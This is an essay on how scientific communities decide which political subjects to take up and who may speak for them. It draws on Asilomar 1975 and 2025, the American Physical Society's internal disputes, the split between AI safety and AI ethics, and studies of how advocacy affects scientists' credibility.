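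The agreement was also less complete than the vote suggests. Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so, and the organisers declined to publish one working group's dissent at length. Peterson records that after an NIH subcommittee drafted the guidelines, four biologists led a petition calling the draft too weak, and a second subcommittee had to revise it. Leaving weapons and gene therapy off the agenda probably made agreement easier, but the same agenda might well have produced nothing if there had been no pause to end and no threat of regulation.

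### Whether it prevented later conflict

The first serious political fight came only 16 months after the conference. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for the second-highest level of containment. The university announced a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected and brought in a city councillor. A weekly paper then put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting Harvard for years, called hearings.

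Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a protester at the hearings holding up a sign that read "No recombination without representation!" The city stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH's. The city agreed, and banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment. Baltimore, who worked at MIT in the same city, complained that the ordinance forbade research the NIH allowed.

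The excluded subjects had little to do with this fight. Vellucci and the residents mainly asked what would go into the sewers and whether such a crowded city was a suitable place for the work. Scientists at Asilomar had spent four days discussing laboratory safety without the people who lived next to the laboratories. The Cambridge board also limited its scope, declaring the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering beyond its charge. A group can therefore keep its agenda narrow while including a wide range of people. The Asilomar organisers might have avoided more trouble by inviting different people than by adding topics.

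Newspapers and their readers also ignored the boundary Baltimore drew. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the public often took recombinant DNA research to be the start of human genetic engineering. In 1975 The New York Times linked it to the idea of creating "armies of obedient slaves".

Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but none became law. Berg believed that people lost interest in a ban once the research seemed likely to lead to commercial products. Opposition also faded in Cambridge, where no residents came to object when the biotechnology company Biogen asked to expand there in 1982. Vellucci privately told the head of another company that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company's taxes and jobs. Berg had feared that the prospect of money would wreck the conference, but it did much to calm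 the conflict afterwards.

The conflict also had some benefits. Scheffler found that companies came to prefer a city with strict, settled rules to one with none. The Genetics Institute, for example, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had never regulated the technique. About 200 residents came to question the plan, the city refused a permit, and the company eventually set up in Cambridge. By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world.

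### What became of the excluded subjects

Biological weapons were a more serious problem than most people at Asilomar knew. The Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to make them with recombinant DNA, and members of its delegation were involved. A debate at Asilomar would probably not have stopped a government willing to break a treaty it had signed. But it might have made other participants less confident that the treaty had settled the matter, especially if Matthew Meselson had been there. The organisers don't seem to have invited Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons.

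*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the Asilomar conference. In 1980 the treaty's members confirmed that it covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. Leaving the subject to diplomats was therefore a sensible division of labour, but the treaty had no system of inspections, so somebody still needed to ask whether governments were obeying it.

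Postponing discussion of human genetic engineering did less harm, because nobody could do it safely in 1975. When the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it a realistic prospect, scientists held informal talks, published a call to hold off, and organised a conference, much as they had in the 1970s. The later summits have opposed making changes that children would inherit.

Modified crops are a harder case to judge. Asilomar's recommendations dealt with keeping organisms inside laboratories, but farmers plant crops outdoors. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky complained that the participants considered only experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses. When modified crops reached the market in the 1990s, people argued about ecology, labelling and corporate control of seeds, and European governments approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. The conference couldn't have settled these questions,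 since nobody could yet engineer a crop plant, but it had left the public with no obvious place to raise them. Distrust of the industry has lasted. Before the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, GMWatch, a website that campaigns against modified crops, asked in an article whether the programme would encourage or suppress concern about conflicts of interest.

### The wider agenda of 2025

The organisers of the anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, made nearly the opposite choices. Cobb, who took part, reports that 300 people came from six continents. They included social scientists, artists, Indigenous people and campaigners for and against modified crops. One of the critics, Kosmehl (2025) of the group Save Our Seeds, attended as one of 50 "Next Generation Leaders". The five themes were biological weapons, AI, synthetic cells, the release of modified organisms and the public's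 role in biotechnology.

The participants published 27 "entreaties" rather than a single conclusion, and each needed support from only a tenth of those attending. Two dealt with using biotechnology in conservation, including attempts to revive extinct animals, and both only set out the arguments on each side. An open agenda evidently doesn't guarantee that people will discuss the hardest subjects. Participants barely discussed research that makes viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had highlighted it, and they did not discuss altering human embryos at all.

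The two meetings suggest that a wider scope brings in critics but makes a joint decision less likely. The comparison is rough, though, because the 2025 meeting was twice as large and more diverse, and nobody there was waiting to restart an experiment.

### Whether AI safety can afford a second cause

*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) calls the Asilomar meeting's reputation "near-mythic", and people often propose a similar meeting for AI. But AI safety advocates can't avoid politics by sticking to laboratory procedure, since many of them want laws and treaties. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 LessWrong post, proposes a rule to limit the topics such advocates take up.

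The post describes an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Listeners wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has attention to spare for zoning, and they start to think of it as one more political cause. The author believes AI is such an asteroid and accepts that "AI safety is politics". The author calls regulating computing power and negotiating treaties load-bearing politics, because the mission requires them, and calls opinions about immigration, feminism or housing in San Francisco "hobby politics". On this view, people who post such opinions enjoy the argument but use up goodwill that the whole movement shares.

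The author proposes that safety organisations take no position on other subjects, that people in prominent roles keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties. These rules are compatible with garrison's argument that partisan allies do no harm, since Bernie Sanders can campaign against superintelligence without an AI safety institute endorsing his health policy.

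The post doesn't measure how much goodwill people lose by voicing stray opinions. Experiments on party cues make some loss plausible, but they tested the effect of a party backing a policy, not of a researcher commenting on housing. The post also attributes part of the division over climate to activists' support for other causes, although politicians and companies did a lot to create that division. Still, the rule is a small burden, so even a small benefit might justify it for the movement's best-known speakers. One commenter offered a counterexample in Richard Stallman, a free-software campaigner who posts about almost everything but whose concern about the climate is still perfectly clear. The author replied that Stallman's manner had repeatedly hurt his own cause.

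Another commenter thought AI safety had been too far from the left. In this view, safety-minded people who were "allergic to the left" joined AI companies to work on alignment and became "enablers" of a race. If they had belonged to the left, they would have been warier of the profit motive and opposed the companies from outside. The author answered that most employees of AI companies are fairly apolitical and like interesting technical work. The author added that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which contradicts the movement's central belief. The commenter pointed to people on the left who do fear extinction.

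Part of the claim could be tested by surveying people who were interested in AI safety before they chose a career, and checking whether those on the left were less likely to join AI companies. Even if they were, that wouldn't show that the race would have been slower if the others had stayed out too. It would show that staying unaligned also has a disadvantage, because a movement's allies influence how its members see their employers.

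The same critic's stronger objection is that concentrated power is part of the AI problem itself. The critic thinks AI will most likely kill everyone by first making a few people so powerful that they become dictators. Techniques for making AI obedient could then help the dictators, as could laws that let only a few organisations have it. Someone who believes this can't treat inequality of power as a side interest. The post's aims include preventing humanity from being "fully disempowered", so the critic can argue from its premises. A third commenter expected AI safety to split between nationalists and internationalists, in which case avoiding left-wing causes would offer little protection.

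### AI safety and AI ethics

The field's largest decision about scope is whether to include AI ethics. *What Is AI Safety? (2025)* examines a simple definition, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. By that definition, work on biased hiring software would count. But researchers and organisations in the field tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, which would exclude such work.

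Bristow and colleagues show that this boundary has political consequences. Using "safety" only for human extinction implies that biased policing software doesn't threaten the safety of those it affects. Calling the ethics field "near-term" can suggest that its members are short-sighted. Beyond terminology, safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Their values also tend to differ, with safety researchers concentrating on the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers on people who are already disadvantaged.

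In 2024, Bristow and colleagues saw signs that this divide was not yet partisan, because some people on both the left and the right took uncontrollable AI seriously and others on both sides dismissed it. They warned that if people came to see two opposing camps, each party could adopt one, and regulation would stall. Their advice includes being a "surprising validator", someone who publicly acknowledges when the other group is right.

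Researchers in each field also criticise the other's scope. Besides the charge that AI safety distracts from present harms, Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument" that AI ethics' calls for justice are often too broad for an engineer to act on.

Researchers rarely argue these points in print. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both.

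| How papers treat the other field | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: little or no discussion of it | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Coexistence: acknowledging it but working separately | 72 | 2.0% |
| Critical bridging: working on shared problems while stating disagreements | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation: trying to discredit it | 32 | 0.9% |

The total of 3,536 papers excludes 19 whose full text was unavailable. Most papers that did not engage with the other side probably just reflect specialisation. Among those that did, attempts at cooperation outnumbered attacks by almost two to one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some advantages in disengagement, such as protecting research funding from political conflict, but warn that it leaves each side's stereotypes of the other uncorrected.

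Widening AI safety to include bias would win allies, but it would also bring in the dispute about race that Idaho's legislators avoided by narrowing their bill on court software. If bias is left out, ethics researchers may publicly oppose safety proposals, as many did with the open letter of 2023. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues for a broader agenda partly because visible benefits now could build support for work on long-term risks.

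The two fields could get some of these benefits without merging. For example, they could support a shared database of AI incidents while still disagreeing about which incidents matter most.

### A test for whether a topic is necessary

A community deciding whether to take up a subject can ask two questions:

1. If everything else the community wants went well and this subject went badly, would the danger remain?
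2. Does one of the community's own proposals already take a side on it?

For the astronomer, the answer to both questions about zoning reform is no. If the answer to either question is yes, the community should take up only the part of the subject that led to that answer. People are good at finding reasons why their favourite cause is essential, so someone who shares the mission but votes for the other party should answer the questions too. The community should also publish what it has left out and who is dealing with it, so that members can object. Some did object when Baltimore stated his exclusions, which they couldn't do when Berg left topics out without saying so.

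Concentrated power is a hard example because it sounds like a left-wing cause in some settings and a right-wing one in others. A commenter in *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an EA Forum discussion, lists tyranny among the problems that could remain even if AI systems did roughly what they were told. A ruler with obedient AI might no longer need the soldiers and officials who can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. If the mission includes keeping humanity in control of its future, the answer to the first question is yes, because this danger would remain. If the mission is only to prevent extinction, the answer depends on whether dictatorship makes extinction more likely. Under either mission, the answer to the second question is yes for a proposal to license AI companies, because licensing would determine who may have the most powerful systems.

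The community therefore needs a position on who may give orders to those systems and who can check them, but not on the ruler's tax or immigration policy. It may have to judge how a particular president has treated independent regulators, and that will look partisan if only one party's president has a bad record. The judgement would be easier to defend if the community published its standard before an election, when nobody knows who will have to meet it.

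Data centres are hard for a different reason. Voters rejected them in nearly all the local ballots held on them in November 2026, so opposing them would bring the AI safety community many allies. For most of the residents' concerns, the answer to the first question is no, because higher electricity bills, noise and lost farmland would not make AI systems harder to control. But if the community wants to limit the computing power used to train AI, the answer to the second question is yes, because it already has a view on the largest data centres.

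It can argue for that limit openly, and residents may support it. Joining a campaign about farmland is different, because a data centre that moves to the next county can train the same models. If AI safety advocates used electricity bills as a pretext for slowing AI down, they would be hiding their real reason from their allies, and would lose those allies as soon as the company offered to pay the bills.

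## Who may speak for a technical community

Once a community has decided which subjects to take up, it has to decide who may take positions on them, and in whose name. A member can speak as a private citizen. People who agree can set up a separate advocacy body, as the donors to the AI super PACs did in 2026. Or a society can take a position on behalf of all its members, even though they joined for another reason, such as its journals and conferences.

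Speaking for a whole society causes the most conflict, because it counts dissenters as supporters. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* describes an American Mathematical Society ballot on President Reagan's missile defence plan and military funding of mathematics. About 7,000 members voted, nearly twice as many as usually voted for the society's officers, and the first resolution against the missile plan passed with 57%. So roughly 3,000 mathematicians belonged to a society that had publicly taken a position they had just voted against. Leaving the main professional society over such a disagreement is harder than leaving a campaign group, because a mathematician who leaves may also lose contact with colleagues.

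The American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body for physicists in the United States, argued for decades about who could speak for it, and left good records. Although the APS is not a technical safety community, many physicists who worried about nuclear weapons belonged to it, and some wanted to speak in its name.

### The atomic scientists' separate federation

The physicists who lobbied Congress after the Second World War did so through new associations, not in the name of their professional society. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which would have given military officers a large part in running atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaching secrecy. Scientists from the wartime bomb laboratories formed local associations to oppose it. In November these joined to create the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American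 Scientists. Its members explained atomic energy to senators and reporters and supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. In August 1946 President Truman signed a version of McMahon's bill, which put a civilian commission in charge. The law still kept strict secrecy and gave the armed forces a formal advisory role, so the scientists didn't get everything they wanted.

A new federation could move quickly because only people who shared its aims had joined. Physicists as a whole were divided. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the most famous, had at first supported the May–Johnson bill, while younger scientists lobbied against it. If the American Physical Society (APS) had tried to speak for everyone, it would have had to overrule one group or the other. Robert Pound of Harvard later recalled, in Physics Today's *Controversy Warms as APS Sets Public-Issue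 Session*, that some members had wanted the society to take a stand on atomic energy after the war and that he had agreed it should not.

But the society could not stay out of the conflict for long. Edward Condon, a former APS president, had advised the Senate committee that worked on McMahon's bill. In 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee attacked him as a security risk, and the APS sent a letter defending him.

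### A selective aloofness

The New York Times treated the Condon letter as a sensation, calling it unprecedented for a society that prided itself on "aloofness from all matters except the intricacies of pure physics" (quoted in Gerjuoy, 2015, *The American Physical Society's Defense of Human Rights*).

That was the society's reputation, but it wasn't quite true. *APS and the Wider World*, a centenary history by Lustig, a former treasurer, records that in 1900, a year after its founding, the society set up a committee to petition Congress for a national bureau of weights and measures. Congress created the bureau in 1901, and Condon was running it when the House committee attacked him. In 1906 the society asked Congress to make government agencies use the metric system. In 1946 its governing Council called for scientists to regain the freedom of research they had before the war.

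In the 1950s the Council also objected publicly when the government refused visas to foreign scientists, including the British physicist Paul Dirac. It defended Allen Astin, Condon's successor at the bureau, after the commerce secretary forced him out. Astin had stood by his staff's finding that a commercial battery additive did nothing.

All these statements concerned physicists' work or their freedom to do it, so few members had reason to object. The Council was especially careful in 1954, when a government board ruled that Oppenheimer was loyal but a security risk. The Council's statement, issued by the society's president, Hans Bethe, conceded that it could not judge whether Oppenheimer met the security rules. Members who had wanted the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer had advised against building, could still agree with the statement, because it objected only to the board's holding that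 advice against him. The Council warned that advisers who feared such treatment might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid".

The society therefore spoke up for physicists but said little about what governments did with physics. In the 1960s some members began to find this hard to defend.

### The Schwartz amendment

In 1967 Charles Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, wrote to Physics Today urging physicists to oppose the Vietnam War. The magazine belongs to the American Institute of Physics, an umbrella organisation that includes the American Physical Society (APS). Its editors refused to print the letter because it did not deal with "physics as physics" or "physicists as physicists", according to Casper's *Physicists and public policy*. Schwartz responded with a petition to amend the APS constitution so that 1% of the members could force a postal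 vote of the whole society on "any matter of concern to the society".

In *Should APS Discuss Public Issues?*, Schwartz explained that he had chosen to require signatures from 1% of members so that calling a vote would not be too easy for an extreme faction or too hard for a respectable minority. The 248 people who signed his own petition were about 1% of the membership. He thought any issue that attracted that many signatures was automatically of concern to the society. He also thought the society should take up a public issue when physicists' technical work was tied to political decisions, or when the country faced a general catastrophe. He put Vietnam in the second group, and admitted that physicists had no "unique competence" to judge it.

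That admission helped his opponents. Casper, who was sympathetic to reform, lists their main arguments:

- Physicists know no more than anyone else about social questions.
- Politics would disrupt meetings and journals that worked well.
- It might endanger government funding and the credibility of physicists who advised officials.
- People who wanted to campaign could join other organisations.

Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, told Physics Today that it would be "a corruption of democracy" if every society discussed politics, regardless of why its members had formed it.

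Reformers could answer most of this. Physicists did have special knowledge of weapons and energy, they relied largely on government money but had never debated what it should fund, and a small circle of advisers already spoke to the government on behalf of science. These are good reasons for a physics society to hold debates and publish studies, but weaker reasons for it to vote on a war, and the amendment dealt only with voting.

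Schwartz's best argument was that if physicists did not take positions, others would judge them by the saying "silence implies consent". If a society never comments on anything, people can infer little from its silence about Vietnam. But the APS had defended Condon, Astin and Oppenheimer, so an outsider might reasonably wonder why it had nothing to say about napalm. It had also recently invited President Johnson to speak at its Washington meeting, which one correspondent in Physics Today's *Discussing the APS amendment* thought had already broken the tradition of keeping out of politics. Another opposed political debate in the society but planned to vote for the amendment, because he thought the magazine had already let politics in and he wanted to restore the balance.

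The same issue listed 16 people whose letters the magazine had not printed. Of these, ten opposed the amendment, two supported it, three would support it with strict conditions, and one opposed it but wanted some limited political action.

### The statement in the envelope

The Council sent out ballots in May 1968 and enclosed its own statement against the amendment. *Electioneering at the polls* collects letters of protest from Schmidt, Montgomery and colleagues. Peter Schmidt of Berkeley wanted a new vote, as did nine physicists at the University of Pittsburgh, some of whom supported the amendment and some of whom opposed it. Peter Montgomery pointed out that the amendment itself would have required the society to enclose a summary of the arguments on both sides.

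The society's president, John Bardeen, and its executive secretary replied with unusual frankness. Members had never before proposed an amendment by petition, so the Council had no procedure to follow. Some Council members thought a statement might unfairly influence the vote, while others thought elected representatives ought to give their opinion, and the second group won a split vote. The Council had wanted to keep its statement separate from the voting instructions, but a second mailing would have cost over $2,000, so it sent both in the same envelope. Bardeen and the secretary conceded that saving money this way was "perhaps unwise".

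The enclosure probably did not change the result. Casper reports that members rejected the amendment by three to one, and it needed two thirds of the votes to pass, so more than 40% of voters would have had to switch sides. But in a dispute about who may speak for the members, the Council addressed them with an authority that Schwartz's supporters did not have, when it was too late for anyone to reply.

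A Physics Today editorial after the vote, *What We Are Not Against*, encouraged physicists to be politically active as individuals and asked only that they not use the respect they had earned in physics to persuade people about other things. Science for the People's *History of SESPA*, the losing activists' own account, says the vote showed that there was "a physics establishment — and the rest of us".

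### Where the politics went

Within a year of the vote, physicists had founded a new organisation outside the society and petitioned for another inside it. At the APS meeting in New York in early 1969, Schwartz and Martin Perl, a physicist at Stanford, launched Scientists for Social and Political Action. About 300 people came to its first meeting and more than 100 paid the $5 fee on the spot, according to Physics Today's *Activist Groups Seek Ways To Bring Science into Politics*. By 1 March it had 20 chapters. That April, 250 members marched to the White House to protest against a planned antiballistic missile system, and physicists visited the offices of more than 60 senators.

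The other organisation came from a petition by Brian Schwartz of MIT, a different Schwartz, for a new division of the society on physics and its social effects. The petition had 550 signatures, more than twice as many as the 1967 petition. Its authors insisted that they wanted discussion, not political action. Bardeen, who had brought a lawyer and a parliamentarian to the society's business meeting, similarly said that the society should discuss political issues but not take stands on them. The members approved the new division by a large majority, and the Forum on Physics and Society began work in January 1972.

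The members had rejected votes on public issues by three to one, but they overwhelmingly accepted a place to discuss them. They seem to have objected more to the society taking sides on their behalf than to politics within it.

The Forum organised debates, gave awards for work on public policy and started a programme that paid physicists to work in Congress for a year. One of the first two fellows joined the staff of a Democratic senator's committee, and the other worked for a Republican congressman. Casper, who chaired the Forum, stressed that it was "in no sense a lineal descendant" of the activist group. But Perl, who co-founded that group, chaired the Forum in 1973, and the Forum's newsletter later described its founders as "radical, sometimes angry". Physics Today had already published a set of letters in September 1972 under the heading *The APS Forum and the New Left* (Thun, Callen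 and colleagues, 1972).

The Forum also had trouble finding speakers for both sides. Casper reports that it could not find a member to defend the government's policy in Indochina, or anyone at all to defend the government's policy on secrecy. A society that takes no position can still seem to have one if only one side is willing to speak at its events.

Some members still wanted the society to accept responsibility for the uses of physics. In 1971 Robert March of the University of Wisconsin proposed amending its constitution to say that physics should improve "the quality of life for all people" and that the society would "shun" activities "judged to contribute harmfully to the welfare of mankind". Letter writers in Physics Today's *The APS Amendment on Professional Responsibility* repeatedly asked who would do the judging. One feared that a fraction of the members would promote their moral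 views "in the name of all members". The amendment lost by 4,388 votes to 3,579, a result the society reported in 1973.

March's proposal won 45% of the votes, compared with about 25% for Schwartz's. The proposals were too different for the results to measure a change of opinion, but the gap suggests that many physicists would accept a public purpose for their society if it did not involve votes on particular issues. Casper thought the phrase about harmful activities had caused the amendment's defeat.

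### "The bum did get elected"

Although members could not vote on public issues, the society's officers still commented on them. In February 1974 the Council adopted President Wolfgang Panofsky's procedure for advising Congress. The president would draft comments, seek endorsement from the Executive Committee or the Council if there was time, and state clearly what level of endorsement the comments had received. A month later Panofsky wrote to a senator in support of a new federal agency for energy research.

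Charles Schwartz objected in the APS Forum on Physics and Society's *The APS and Public Affairs* (1974), a newsletter that printed four physicists' views. He called the procedure "unwise in the extreme" because it let one person speak for everyone. This was consistent with his earlier wish for the society to take a position on Vietnam, since he had always wanted the members to decide. He also complained that Panofsky had not mentioned that he directed a laboratory with an interest in federal research. Panofsky replied that he spoke as the president and not for the members, and pointed out that he had been elected.

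Panofsky's letter shows how hard that distinction is to maintain. He told the senator that the Executive Committee had endorsed the letter, as his procedure required. But he began with the issues on which "the Society wishes to address its comments" and later moved to "my view" and "my conviction", so a busy reader could not easily have told which opinions were the Society's and which were his own. Panofsky admitted the general problem when he wrote that officers who use their titles "implicate the membership, even if they do not speak *for* the membership".

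Two other contributors thought the society should give advice without taking positions. Joel Primack argued that public questions usually depend on values, where physicists have no more authority than anyone else, and that people would trust the society's technical studies less if it became identified with a political position. He preferred to leave campaigning to individuals and to bodies such as the Federation of American Scientists. Casper added that a society which spoke only when its members agreed could comment on the metric system and research funding, but not on the controversies where Congress most needed help. He wanted the society to list the main technical questions in a dispute and get advocates on each side to answer them in public.

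Panofsky answered that choosing a study's topic and the people to carry it out already takes political judgement. He was right that there is no clear boundary between technical and political judgement, but some practices commit members to a political position much less than others. For example, when named physicists answer a published list of questions, the answers commit only those physicists.

### From studies to stands

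In 1975 the society created a Panel on Public Affairs to advise the Council and organise studies. Its reports covered subjects such as reactor safety, nuclear waste and, in 1987, laser and particle-beam weapons. The 1987 report concluded that researchers needed at least ten more years to find out whether such weapons could work against missiles. Lustig says the report considerably influenced decisions about Reagan's missile defence plan, which is what Primack would have predicted for a technical study.

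The panel soon decided that its work included human rights, and its subcommittee on the international freedom of scientists started in 1976. Gerjuoy reports that some members thought this was also "too political". The committee wrote to governments about imprisoned scientists and organised small groups, usually of three people. Each group adopted one persecuted scientist and wrote to him or her regularly. The number of groups rose from 63 in 1983 to a peak of 101 in 1986. In 1985 all but two of the 84 scientists they supported were in the Soviet Union, so the programme shrank as Soviet scientists gained their freedom. Ten groups remained in 2000, and the committee ended the programme in 2001.

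The letter groups mostly avoided the problem of speaking for others, because the society organised the groups but volunteers wrote the letters themselves. A physicist who disapproved could choose not to write.

The Council was becoming bolder. In 1979 it supported the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of women's rights in the US constitution. It also resolved, by 13 votes to 10 with two abstentions, that the society of roughly 30,000 members would not hold meetings in states that had not ratified the amendment. In 1983 the Council issued a statement on nuclear arms control, which Lustig calls unprecedented and which Reagan's science adviser attacked. The Council took these positions without a vote of the members, who had earlier refused to let 1% of their number call a vote on such issues.

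Even practical issues such as funding can divide a scientific society. In the 1980s particle physicists wanted a huge accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, and physicists in other fields feared it would use up their funding. In January 1991 the society's Council said that the government should build it, but not at the expense of other research, which was close to taking both sides. When the House of Representatives voted to cancel the project in 1992, the society's leaders were embarrassed by how little they had done to support it.

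### The climate statements

In November 2007 the Council adopted a statement on climate change that included the sentence "The evidence is incontrovertible: Global warming is occurring" and called for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Critics collected signatures from more than a hundred current and former members for a far more sceptical replacement. The signatories were a small minority in a society of over 40,000, too few to force a ballot even under Schwartz's rule. The Council rejected their text in 2009. The next year it added a commentary in which it conceded that scientists rarely use the word "incontrovertible".

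Two resignations made the dispute famous. Harold Lewis, who left in 2010, had chaired the society's 1975 study of reactor safety, so he did not object to physicists examining a public controversy. Ivar Giaever, a Nobel laureate, left in 2011, complaining that members could debate whether the proton's mass changes over time, but not the evidence for global warming. Newspapers and websites that doubted climate science reported both departures widely. In 2015, after a long review, the Council adopted a new statement without the disputed word.

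The evidence of warming was very strong, so the critics were wrong about the climate, but they had a better case against the wording of the 2007 statement. It combined a measurement, a forecast and a policy, and a member who accepted the measurement but doubted the policy had no way to say so. The word "incontrovertible" made this worse by implying that dissenting physicists were unreasonable as well as outvoted. The Council's earlier statement about Oppenheimer had kept the questions it could judge separate from the rest.

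The society also responded much as it had in 1972, by creating a new unit for discussion, this time a group on the physics of climate.

### Whether the refusal prevented politicisation

The 1968 vote prevented a ballot on Vietnam, which might have split the society, but it did not keep politics out. Within eight years the society had gained a forum, a panel and a human rights committee, and by 1983 it was making statements that most members had apparently not wanted in 1968.

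The vote was only one cause of this. The war, the missile debate and a shortage of jobs would have pushed physicists towards politics whatever the rules, and the society might have created the same committees if the amendment had passed. The dates fit the activists' claim that the defeat led them to organise separately, but they might have done so even if they had won.

The new institutions still had some advantages over a general right to call votes, since debates and technical studies gave legislators something useful without committing every member to a conclusion. The main weakness was that the power to speak for the society moved to the Council, where members had less control over it. Panofsky's requirement to state the level of endorsement was a good remedy, because a reader who learns that a Council approved a boycott by 13 votes to 10 will not mistake the decision for the opinion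 of 30,000 physicists.

Members now also complain when the society says too little. As the Trump administration tried to cut research budgets, APS (2025) asked members to join a campaign to persuade Congress that federal support for science was essential. In *Advocacy for Physics and for Physicists* (2025), a group of members questioned how well the society's response served its members, given its stated commitment to values that the administration opposed. Congress later rejected most of the cuts and restored over $10 billion to four science agencies (APS, 2026), though many other groups had also lobbied for that. A society that regularly takes public positions will find it hard to convince people that it means nothing by staying silent on a subject.

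### What a political statement costs

The physicists who worried about credibility in 1968 could not measure it. Researchers have since run experiments, and the results seem contradictory at first.

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements from an invented climate scientist. The statements ranged from a plain report of findings to support for a particular policy. People found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six cases, including when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but less credible when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the groups.

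With about 206 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations between two groups. It could therefore have missed a small loss of credibility, but probably not a large one.

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, found much clearer harm. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told some of 4,260 Americans that the scientific journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020, and showed the others something unrelated to politics. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted Nature much less, and far fewer of them asked to see its articles on Covid-19 vaccines when offered them. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.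 Nature's editors replied in 2023 that they would still endorse candidates when the occasion demanded, which is close to Schwartz's view of silence.

For *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Alabrese, Capozza and Garg had about 3,700 Americans rate invented academics whose Twitter posts showed different political leanings. Participants found politically neutral scientists the most credible. The more strongly the posts leaned in either direction, the less credible participants found the scientist and the less they wanted to read the scientist's work, especially if they leaned the other way.

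| Kind of statement | Who made it | Cost to credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Call for action, or for limits on power plant emissions | A climate scientist | None detected |
| Support for more nuclear power stations | A climate scientist | Some, for the scientist only |
| Posts that show a political leaning | Academics | Greater the stronger the leaning |
| Endorsement of a presidential candidate | A scientific journal | Large among the opponent's supporters, and extending to scientists in general |

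The results fit together if people mainly punish scientists for taking a party's side, and much less for recommending a remedy within their own field. The nuclear result fits less well, perhaps because people disliked the policy or thought a climate scientist knew little about reactors. The experiments also differ too much for the table to prove this explanation. For example, Zhang reported Trump's and Biden's supporters separately, while Kotcher and colleagues' main result is an average across everyone, which can hide losses on one side.

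None of the three studies tested a statement by a membership society or measured the harm such a statement can do within the community. The APS's call for lower emissions resembled the kind of statement that did not hurt the scientist's standing with the public in Kotcher and colleagues' study, yet a Nobel laureate left the society over it. A society needs to consider both whether a statement will make outsiders trust it less and whether its members consented to it.

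A separate advocacy body solves only the problem of consent. Nature belongs to a publisher and its editors speak only for themselves, but its endorsement still lowered Trump supporters' trust in scientists who had nothing to do with it. AI safety has no society that could speak for the whole field or deny that someone else does. When a few AI researchers and companies pay for election campaigns, other researchers can truthfully say nobody asked them, but voters who dislike the campaigns may still trust those researchers less.

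## Whether rules set early last, and whether they help in a dispute

The American Physical Society's Council had to invent a voting procedure during the dispute over Charles Schwartz's petition, so his supporters could complain about the procedure as well as the result. People who favour early norms want to avoid this problem by settling the rules while a community is small and calm. They claim that early rules last and that they help in a serious dispute, but there is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

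### The arguments for and against acting early

A small group can agree more easily than a large one. Suppose each member has a 95% chance of accepting a proposed rule. Ten members will all accept it about 60% of the time, but fifty will do so only about 8% of the time. A large community can vote instead of waiting for everyone to agree, but its members must first agree on who may vote and what majority is enough.

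Newcomers also tend to accept the rules they find. They chose to join, and those who dislike the rules can go elsewhere, so the founders have to persuade only one another. Finally, a rule favours nobody in particular if members write it before they know who will be on which side. For example, people can discuss a policy on sponsors without attacking or defending anyone's employer if they do it before an arms manufacturer offers to sponsor a conference.

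But founders can't foresee what people will fight about. When the pandemic came, for example, LessWrong's moderators had to make exceptions to their rule against political posts. Founders may also write rules that keep themselves in charge, and newcomers who learn those rules will also learn to accept the founders' power. Members may ignore an old rule under pressure, especially if most of them joined after the people who wrote it left.

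These objections apply more to some rules than to others. To write a list of forbidden topics, founders have to predict which topics will cause trouble. They need much less foresight to decide who settles a disagreement and how the losers can appeal. But a procedure can still entrench the founders if it makes them the judges.

For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 40 leaders of 34 Reddit forums, fan-run wikis, and servers in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites. Few leaders had a set of rules in mind when they started. Most looked for another community's rules to use as a template, and some Fediverse leaders copied a complete set and never changed it. One wiki leader recalled the early days as "the wild west", with no rules until bad behaviour and poor content had become a problem.

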